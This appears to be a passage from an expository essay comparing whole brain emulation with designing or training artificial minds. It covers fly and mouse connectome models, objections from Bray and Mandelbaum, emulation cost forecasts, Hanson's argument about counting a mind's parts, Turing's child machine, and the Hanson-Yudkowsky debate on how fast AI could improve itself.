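input = W × Σ sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The sum covers all the neurons that have just fired, and *W* is the strength of a single synapse, which in this model is the same throughout the brain. If signals arrive through 20 excitatory synapses and 15 inhibitory ones at about the same time, the total is 20W − 15W = 5W.

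The synapse counts came from the connectome, and the signs came from earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The other values came from previous studies of flies, so Shiu and colleagues had to adjust only *W*. They chose a value that made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate when they activated the model's sugar sensors 100 times a second. This neuron helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through.

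They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to different tastes, and which were necessary or sufficient for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. They checked these predictions against recordings from real flies and experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding.

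This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring and signs can explain a lot about simple behaviour. But feeding and grooming are responses to a clear stimulus, and scientists already knew a good deal about the circuits involved. The model's neurons never fire unless something activates them, and it leaves out gap junctions, learning, and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine, so it is much weaker evidence on whether the connectome can explain courtship or memory. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which presents the model as a sign of the field's progress.

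In a 2024 model of part of the fly's visual system, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to fill in what the connectome omits. This part of the system repeats similar circuits in columns, much as an image-recognition network repeats the same operation across a picture. The researchers combined detailed maps of a few columns into a model with 721 columns and about 45,000 neurons. The connectome determined which neurons were connected, and gene activity data helped determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers did not know the strength of each type of synapse or how quickly each type of neuron responded, so they estimated these through training.

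To find these values, the researchers showed the model scenes from an animated film and trained it to work out how everything was moving. Afterwards, many of the model's neurons behaved like their counterparts in real flies, although the researchers had not trained it to match recordings from those neurons. Some responded only when part of the image got brighter, and others responded most to movement in a particular direction. When the researchers altered the wiring or the signs, the model reproduced the fly's visual system much less well, so the match depended on the connectome.

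The method required the researchers to know that this part of the brain detects motion. Choosing a training task would be much harder for a region whose purpose nobody understands. This weakens one of the main advantages claimed for emulation, that engineers can copy a brain without knowing what its parts are for.

Other researchers have given digital flies realistic bodies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and a 2024 version used the visual model of Lappalainen's team to follow another fly. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a digital fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly to imitate real flies. A video of a lifelike digital fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. Anyone who claims to have emulated one should show that scrambling the copied wiring ruins the behaviour, and that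 silencing particular neurons has the same effects as in a real fly.

### From flies to mice

The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain. The MICrONS project published it in 2025. The map contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly has. Software detected the synapses, and people have corrected the mapping of only a small fraction of the neurons.

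Before preserving the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare each neuron's activity with its connections. In a companion study, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, even after allowing for how close together they were. So wiring contains information about function in mammals as well as flies, but this tendency is not nearly enough to predict what each neuron will do.

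Data that combines wiring and activity from the same animal is very rare. Recording activity will probably remain harder than mapping wiring, because scientists can take years to image preserved tissue but have to record a living brain quickly and without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and about a million neurons in mice, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. Most of these recordings track calcium, which changes too slowly to reveal every spike.

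Eth (2017) argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulating a human brain probably requires very large numbers of tiny probes that can study the inside of synapses in living tissue. No such technology exists. Zanichelli and colleagues propose instead to learn the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then use those rules to interpret scans of larger brains.

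One test is under way in zebrafish. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single young fish for two hours, and are now mapping the same fish's connectome. If they could predict the recorded activity from the map, and then do the same for other fish, the proposal would look much stronger. Going from fish to people would still be a big step, though a smaller one if the human cortex repeats one basic circuit.

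### Does emulation require cells?

In *Brain emulation requires cells*, the biologist Dennis Bray (2012) calls attempts to build a brain on a computer naive. He asks how a single line of code could represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins that interact in complicated ways. He adds that brains send signals in loops, that they have no separate hardware and software, and that cells store past experience in their chemistry. In his view, a machine that reproduced the human brain might need to be made of something like cells.

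Loops are not a serious obstacle, because computers routinely simulate systems with feedback, such as the weather. An emulation also need not represent each synapse with one line of code. Sandberg and Bostrom's sixth level includes chemical concentrations, and deeper levels include proteins. They would reply to Bray that a part can be very complicated inside and still have a fairly simple effect on its surroundings. A petrol engine involves trillions of trillions of molecules, but someone can predict a car's speed using only a few numbers about the engine.

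Nobody yet knows whether synapses are like this, and finding out will take experiments. Bray recommends materials other than silicon only for reproducing the human brain itself, and says that engineers who want ever more intelligent machines should use silicon. If he is right, copying a brain may be a bad way to build general intelligence, but other ways remain open.

A 2009 essay in The New Atlantis criticised claims that a computer had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The simulation left out nearly everything inside each neuron except its electrical firing, and nobody knew whether the missing details mattered. A physicist replied in the comments that small inaccuracies can't matter much because neurons are so noisy. According to the essay, though, small errors might build up into very different behaviour.

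Which of them is right depends partly on the kind of error. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs, and the model gets each one wrong by about 10 percent. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.1 percent. But if the model makes every input 10 percent too strong, the total is also 10 percent too high. Noise in real brains is therefore a good reason not to worry about random errors in a scan, but a much weaker reason to leave out something like dopamine, because omitting it would bias many neurons in the same direction.

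Errors in modelling individual neurons don't always average out. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating one neuron could affect an animal's decision about what it had sensed. They suggest finding out which details matter by building the most detailed model possible of a small system, then simplifying it until its behaviour changes.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum notes that neurochemicals affect people's moods, motives and experiences. He thinks this leaves two possibilities. The first is that conscious experience depends on the living material of the brain, as in the biological theory of consciousness the philosopher Ned Block has defended, so software could never have it. The second is that experience depends on how the brain's parts interact, as global workspace theory implies, but the relevant parts might be smaller than neurons. A copy would then need far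 more information than a connectome provides, and if it needed every molecule, emulation would be hopeless for a very long time.

Defenders of emulation can accept much of this. Sandberg and Bostrom never claimed that a connectome would be enough, and most participants in their workshop expected to need more detail. There are also many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule. By their estimates, adding chemical concentrations would take 125 times as much storage as a fourth-level model, while tracking every molecule would take about 40 billion times as much. Computing power is a bigger problem, since even adding the concentrations would take ten million times as much.

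Mandelbaum also argues that the biological theory would make emulation useless for producing superintelligence. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. It would then have no reason to work on anything. It might not even have beliefs, if a belief has to combine with desires to produce action.

But in a good emulation, the copied neurons would affect one another and the simulated muscles just as the originals did. If the original person got up to make lunch when her blood sugar fell, the copy should also get up, read the recipe and chop the onions, whether or not it felt hungry or really wanted lunch. So the biological theory is a serious objection to emulation as a way to survive death, but a much weaker one to emulation as a way to produce intelligent behaviour.

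Mandelbaum's worry about motivation applies more strongly to a copy that leaves out the relevant chemistry. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice hardly moved, and starved unless the researchers treated them. An emulated human brain with accurate wiring but no working model of dopamine might do nothing for a similar reason, and we could explain that without a theory of consciousness.

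### How much, and how soon?

Mapping neurons is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 100 billion would cost $10 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the actual cost with the same methods would probably be higher.

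These figures roughly match a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the trust put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. The trust expected human correction of the tracing to cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. If this holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to well under $1 billion.

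Storing the images would be harder than storing the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, about 250,000 times the 8,000 terabytes needed for a fourth-level model. Compression can greatly reduce this. Engineers could also delete images once software had traced the neurons in them, but they couldn't then go back for details that turned out to matter.

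Running the model also takes a lot of memory and communication between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second, which a single modern chip can provide. But it needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest chip they considered has 288 gigabytes, so the work would have to be split among four to seven chips that constantly exchange signals. For larger brains, memory and communication become the main hardware limits.

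In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when computers would be powerful enough to emulate a human brain, and concluded that this should be possible before 2050 if the fifth level is detailed enough. Sandberg later put the chance of human emulation by 2064 at 50 percent. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes such a simulation as "likely a few decades away". All these forecasts are very uncertain, partly because they depend on which details of the brain matter. At least one forecast has already proved too optimistic. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate rodent brain tissue, said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later put large sums into the related Human Brain Project, which produced useful tools and data but no such brain.

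Forecasts for small animals are easier to check. The research overview for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, could be faithfully emulated within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. It identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and people could speed up progress considerably.

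## Is it easier to design a mind or to copy one?

The number of parts in a mind matters more to someone designing it than to someone copying it, who needn't know what most of the parts do. The economist Robin Hanson bases an argument for emulation on this difference.

### Brains and brain cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson assumes that engineers have to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI requires substitutes for nearly everything useful that a brain does, while emulation requires a substitute only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Cells also feed and repair themselves, but an emulation can leave that out.

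Emulation also needs scanners and fast computers. Hanson argues that this doesn't change the comparison much, because simpler cells would need less detailed scans and smaller computers. The main question is whether brain cells or whole brains are easier to model, and he expects cells to be easier. Researchers have already modelled some of the cells that first process sights and sounds, and their function in the brain looks fairly simple to him.

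Hanson explains in *How Good 99% Brains?* why he expects whole brains to be much harder. Programmers can measure part of a program by its lines of code, which roughly reflect how much there is to understand, or by the computing power it uses. These measures can differ greatly, since ten lines that sharpen every frame of a film may keep a computer busy for an hour, while a million-line program for tax returns finishes in a second. Hanson suspects a brain region's volume is more like computing power. If so, neuroscientists who understood the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might understand less than 1 percent of its "code".

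Some invented numbers show how the number of parts affects the choice. Suppose that designing each part of a mind takes 10 person-years. Suppose also that emulation takes 20,000 person-years for scanning and computing, plus 10 for each of 3,000 types of cell:

Designing N parts = 10 × N person-years

Copying = 20,000 + 3,000 × 10 = 50,000 person-years

Designing a mind with 1,000 parts would take 10,000 person-years, a fifth of the work of copying one. With 20,000 parts, design would take 200,000 person-years, four times the work of copying. Designing and copying would take the same amount of work at 5,000 parts.

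The figure of 3,000 cell types is roughly realistic. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells into 3,313 groups by which genes were active. Cells in different groups may still behave alike, so engineers might not need a separate model for each group. The model of the fly's brain that predicted feeding and grooming, for example, used the same equation for every neuron. But signalling molecules and learning rules could make cells much harder to model than that success suggests.

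Hanson accepts that an artificial mind could be simpler than a good model of a brain cell. This could happen if people found a much simpler design for intelligence than the one that evolved, and if the evolved design depended on details of brain cells that no model could leave out. He thinks this is unlikely. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so natural selection would have strongly favoured a simpler one that worked as well.

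### Does a designer have to understand every part?

Hanson's weakest premise is that designers need to understand whatever they replace. A reader of *How Good 99% Brains?* replied that the real alternative to emulation was to train a simple learning system on a lot of data. The system would become complicated by adapting to the data, so nobody would have to write its parts.

Language models have since shown that this can work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which nobody at Anthropic wrote. In the invented example, suppose that developing and running a training process takes 30,000 person-years and that training then forms the parts by itself. It would take about the same amount of work to produce 1,000 parts as 20,000, so training would be easier than copying in both cases. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against writing a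 mind by hand than against training one.

He could still be right if a good learner needs many built-in parts. A child's brain, for example, is already partly organised before the child learns to read. People would then have to design as many parts as a newborn's mind has, which could be many.

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler criticises the comparison between emulating a brain and running an old program on a new computer. People emulate an old processor because it is simpler than the programs that run on it. Tyler thinks most of a brain's complexity is instead in its small components and in the outside world, because its large-scale organisation mostly forms by itself as those components interact with one another and with that world. Engineers who understood the components well enough to copy a brain might then be able to grow one.

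The size of the human genome gives this some support. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which takes 2 bits to store because there are four possibilities, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That is roughly a ten-millionth of the 8,000 terabytes in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a copy at the level of individual neurons. The genome is too small to specify every connection in an adult brain, so growth and learning must produce much of the brain's organisation. But a short set of instructions can be extremely hard to find, as with Levin's search, and the genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it.

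### Turing's child machine

In 1950, Alan Turing considered both writing a mind and growing one. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, 60 people working every day for 50 years could write about 1.1 billion digits if they discarded none, so Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

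Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so it would be fairly easy to program. Programmers would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

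Turing also realised that rewards and punishments teach slowly. A yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so a pupil who had to guess a poem one letter at a time would need about five answers per letter. Turing therefore wanted teachers to instruct the machine in some kind of language too. Language models get more information from each example than his pupil would, because they see the correct next token during training, not just whether a guess was right. With 100,000 possible tokens, the correct one can provide as much information as about 17 yes-or-no answers.

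Turing's first hope has held up well. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines a language model with the same design as GPT-2 in about 300 lines of code, although those lines rely on much larger libraries. Turing's assumption that a machine would need about as much education as a child has held up less well. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

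### Birds, planes and the mess evolution leaves

People who favour design often point out that engineers didn't learn to fly by copying birds. Tyler adds that submarines don't closely resemble fish and that water filters weren't made by scanning kidneys. He expects brain emulation to be about as popular as planes with flapping wings, because he thinks other kinds of intelligent machine will arrive first.

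Aircraft show that evolution's solution to a problem need not be the only one, or the easiest to build. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. Early aircraft designers separated these jobs, using fixed wings for lift and a propeller for thrust, which made each much easier to test and improve. The Wright brothers tried about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel in 1901. Although they didn't copy birds, watching how birds kept their balance helped them work out how to steer.

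The comparison with flight is less helpful as a guide to general intelligence. The Wrights could easily tell whether a machine was flying, and flying was the only thing birds do that they wanted it to do. A plane can't land on a twig, find its own food or build a nest. A chess program is like a plane because it does one job without resembling the brain. Designing general intelligence may be like learning to fly if intelligence is compact, but more like building a machine that does everything a bird does if it is an ensemble. We can't tell from the comparison which of these is right.

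Copying is sometimes the better method. Around 1980, people with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cows. To replace it, scientists copied human insulin rather than inventing a new molecule. They put the genes for human insulin into bacteria, which then produced it. Later researchers altered the molecule to make it act faster or last longer, but they started with a copy. Copying worked well because insulin is small and its exact structure was known, and neither is true of a brain.

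In the 1990s, the AI researcher Randall Davis gave a more general reason to prefer design. Evolution can't start again with a clean plan, so it adds new parts to old ones and keeps whatever works well enough. One of his examples was the human eye, where light has to pass through other layers of the retina before it reaches the cells that detect it, while an octopus's eye has those cells in front. Another was the urge to breathe, which depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so a diver who breathes too hard before a dive can run short of oxygen without feeling the need for air. Davis suspected that the mind was just as untidy, and compared it to a computer program that people had patched for 400,000 years.

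If Davis is right, a designer could leave out much that a copier would have to include, and it would be a mistake to expect a neat theory of human intelligence. He concluded that researchers should explore many possible kinds of intelligence, since the human kind might be quite peculiar.

If the brain is untidy, that is also a reason to copy it, because someone copying it doesn't have to make sense of its design. It can also be hard to tell which of its oddities are useless. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that some cells in the retina guide light, like optical fibres, through the layers in front of the detectors, so the eye's odd arrangement causes less trouble than it seems to. Hanson's point about the resources brains use doesn't fully answer Davis. Evolution can make a brain efficient without making its design simple, and it can't reach a better design if every small step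 towards it makes the animal worse off.

### Learning from the brain without copying it

Tyler objects to scanning and running a particular brain, but he accepts the middle course of looking to the brain for clues.

Since the 1950s, researchers have argued about how closely to follow the brain. In a 1988 essay reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two early research programmes. Newell and Simon tried to make a mind by writing programs that used symbols to represent facts about the world. Frank Rosenblatt tried to model the brain with perceptrons, simple networks that learned by adjusting their connections. His approach was far looser than emulation, because he was interested in how networks of neurons learn in general, not in the wiring of any particular brain.

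Rosenblatt thought it was hard to specify intelligent behaviour and then design something that would produce it. He preferred to ask what kind of system could develop an ability by itself, and argued that researchers could answer this without first knowing what structure the ability required. Modern training is based on this idea, which contradicts Hanson's premise about understanding.

Rosenblatt's programme nearly ended anyway. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections needed an impractically large number of units for some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of active inputs was odd or even. The proof did not apply to networks with more layers, but many researchers gave up on those too. By 1970 symbolic AI had almost all the money and students.

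The Dreyfus brothers think the symbolic programme failed because it assumed that people act intelligently by using a theory of the world. They argue that common sense is mostly know-how. A child learns how water and sand behave by playing with them for years, without learning any laws of physics. Programmers who tried to write this knowledge down as rules found that applying the rules took yet more common sense.

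The Dreyfus brothers also doubted that neural networks would succeed. A network has to apply what it has learned to new cases, but any set of examples fits many different rules. They suggested that a network might generalise as people do only if it had the size, layout and initial connections of a human brain, as well as human needs and a human body. Language models have none of these, yet they answer many common-sense questions much as people do. This may be because they learn from text written by people with bodies and needs. If so, the brothers could be right that common sense comes from having a human body and human needs, but wrong that a machine must have them to acquire it.

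In 2012 *Nature* asked Brooks and Hassabis, among others, whether the brain was a good model for machine intelligence. Hassabis thought AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a valuable source of ideas. He wanted them to study its algorithms, meaning how it represents the world and what it does with those representations, without reproducing every cell. He thought discoveries about the brain could suggest new algorithms, and that finding an existing algorithm in the brain would be evidence that that algorithm could form part of a general intelligence.

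There are good examples of both designing and copying. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on findings about the visual cortex of cats, and his work led to the networks that later dominated the field. In 2015 a DeepMind team taught a program to play Atari games partly by having it replay stored experiences, a method the team described as biologically inspired. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Sutton had already developed a learning method for computers that uses this difference.

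Other important advances owe little to the brain. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and the form of gradient descent that trains it has no agreed counterpart in the brain. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who also contributed to the *Nature* discussion, argued that computers and brains are likely to work differently because signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a processor. The brain therefore has to do many things at once, while computers have enough speed and memory to use methods that would be hopeless for a brain. Deep Blue, for example, evaluated some 200 million chess moves a second.

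Brooks worried that, because scientists had modelled the brain as a computer for 70 years, engineers who then modelled computers on the brain might only reproduce their own assumptions. This is a reasonable warning about vague comparisons, but it applies less to specific findings such as the dopamine signal, which researchers can test in animals.

The best remaining reason to study the brain may be that it learns from so little data. Llama 3 was trained on far more text than any person reads, which suggests that people either learn in a better way or start with more useful structure. If neuroscientists discovered which, engineers could use the answer without copying anyone's memories.

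### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about many of these questions on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about whether progress depends on a few insights into the basic architecture of thinking or on a vast amount of particular knowledge and skills.

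Yudkowsky expected about ten important insights to be enough to design a mind, and perhaps only one or two. One of his reasons was the g factor, which he took as a sign that something general makes people better at thinking. Another was that humans have completely outdone chimpanzees, although the two species are closely related.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replies that mutual help or shared brain chemistry could also make abilities correlate. He credits human success mainly to culture, since discoveries could accumulate once people were able to pass them on well enough. He also points out that most of the economic value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

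Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team make even better tools. But the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community.

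Later reviewers have compared Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote down common-sense knowledge as logical statements. Hanson thought Cyc was promising because it had so much content. Yudkowsky thought the statements meant almost nothing to the program, and suggested replacing the English words with arbitrary labels to see what the program could still do. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Modern AI systems learned common sense without importing it from Cyc. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic.

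Yudkowsky was also closer to right about brain emulation. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI than after them, while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. AI is now far ahead, but both men were very uncertain about dates, so this should count for less than the evidence from Cyc.

Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky how much AI systems would be able to share. Yudkowsky expected their designs to differ so much that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, or even improvements to their code. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in other technologies, and most leading language models now use some version of the transformer. Researchers can often adapt a model trained on one task to another, or attach a language model to one that processes images.

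Some reviewers think this gives Hanson too much credit. Companies still train many models from scratch, and averaging the parameters of two models usually works only if both started as copies of the same model. People also do most of the sharing, whereas Yudkowsky was mainly discussing exchanges between the AI systems themselves.

Hanson was clearly closer to right about the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms mattered much more, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human. Most of the progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in computation. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that finding a good algorithm may take far more computing power than running it. His claim about the desktop could therefore still be true, but he had not expected finding the algorithm to take so much.

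It is harder to judge whether content or architecture mattered more. AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence for the importance of architecture. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow systems to need little human content. Language models are far more general, and they combine a fairly simple architecture, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, with the vast content Hanson expected, which they learn from human writing. Neither clearly predicted that a simple architecture would learn nearly all its content from ordinary text.

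One reviewer scored Hanson slightly ahead overall, but several readers disagreed. They often couldn't agree on what the two had predicted, which limits how much we can learn from the score.

### What the number of parts implies for the pace of progress

The essay on compact intelligence holds that making a mind smarter brings steeper returns if intelligence is compact. A formula that computer engineers use, called Amdahl's law, shows why. Suppose a general process does a share *s* of the work in every task, and specialised processes do the rest. If the general process becomes *k* times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of:

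speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If the general process takes up 90 percent of the time spent on each task, making it ten times faster makes every task about 5.3 times faster. If it takes up 20 percent, the same improvement makes every task only about 1.2 times faster, and engineers have to improve the specialised processes separately.

The difference grows if AI research is one of the tasks, because a better AI can help to improve itself. Suppose the first doubling of the general process's speed takes a year, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If the general process does 20 percent of the research, the second doubling takes 16 months and the third takes 23. If it does 90 percent, the second doubling takes 10 months and the third and fourth take about 9 each. But progress then slows, with the sixth doubling taking 12 months and the seventh 16, because the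 specialised tenth of the work has become the bottleneck.

Nobody knows the real values, and they probably differ between tasks. The experiments on transfer suggest that some improvements help in many subjects and others in only one. The formula also assumes that the specialised processes don't change. A universally adaptable system could get better at building them, which would ease the bottleneck.

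AI progress could be fast even if intelligence is made of many specialised parts. A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* pointed out that AI might need many small insights, but the first AI that is better than human researchers might produce 10 or 100 times as many each week as the best human. Hanson himself expected an economy with intelligent machines to grow very quickly, but he expected many companies to share the growth because no single team could make all the necessary discoveries. The number of parts may therefore affect who benefits from progress as much as how fast it is.

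Work on brain emulation could go on for years without producing anything that looked intelligent, because an incomplete copy might do very little. Once a copy worked, its owners could run many more and speed them up as computers improved. A thousand copies of one good engineer could do a lot of research even if nobody had learned how to make an engineer more intelligent.

### The routes in late 2026

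The main routes differ in what people have to understand and in how far they have come.

| Route | What people have to understand | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a mind by hand | What every part should do | Useful programs for particular subjects, but no general intelligence |
| Training a network | How to set up and score learning | The most general AI systems so far |
| Algorithm search | How to generate and test candidates | New algorithms and learning rules, but no whole mind |
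| Emulation | How brain cells and synapses work and change | Partial models of worms and flies, but no complete emulation |

Training is well ahead of emulation, but this doesn't prove that it is inherently easier, because AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year while emulation is still a tiny field. Tyler predicted a gap like this, since a partly intelligent program can earn money to fund the next one, whereas an emulation has few uses until it works. Even so, more money would not quickly make up for emulation's shortage of data from living brains.

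Training has shown that people can create broad abilities without scanning a brain, which supports design in one sense. It gives much less support to design in the strict sense of writing each step, because people chose the architecture, data and objective of today's models but not the algorithms inside them. Developers are more like plant breeders, who can produce a sweeter apple without knowing which chemical reactions make it sweet.

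Training on human writing also involves some copying. Language models do not reproduce the structure of anyone's brain, but they learn to predict text that billions of people wrote. That text contains the results of thousands of years of search by human minds, so a designer who relies on it is not starting from nothing.

AlphaGo Zero is a clearer success for design, since people supplied only the rules of Go and a learning method. But it could play only one game. Researchers could test design more broadly by training a system in artificial worlds, without human writing or recordings of human behaviour, and measuring how quickly it learned ordinary human tasks. If it learned them about as fast as a language model of similar size, designers could rely much less on existing minds.
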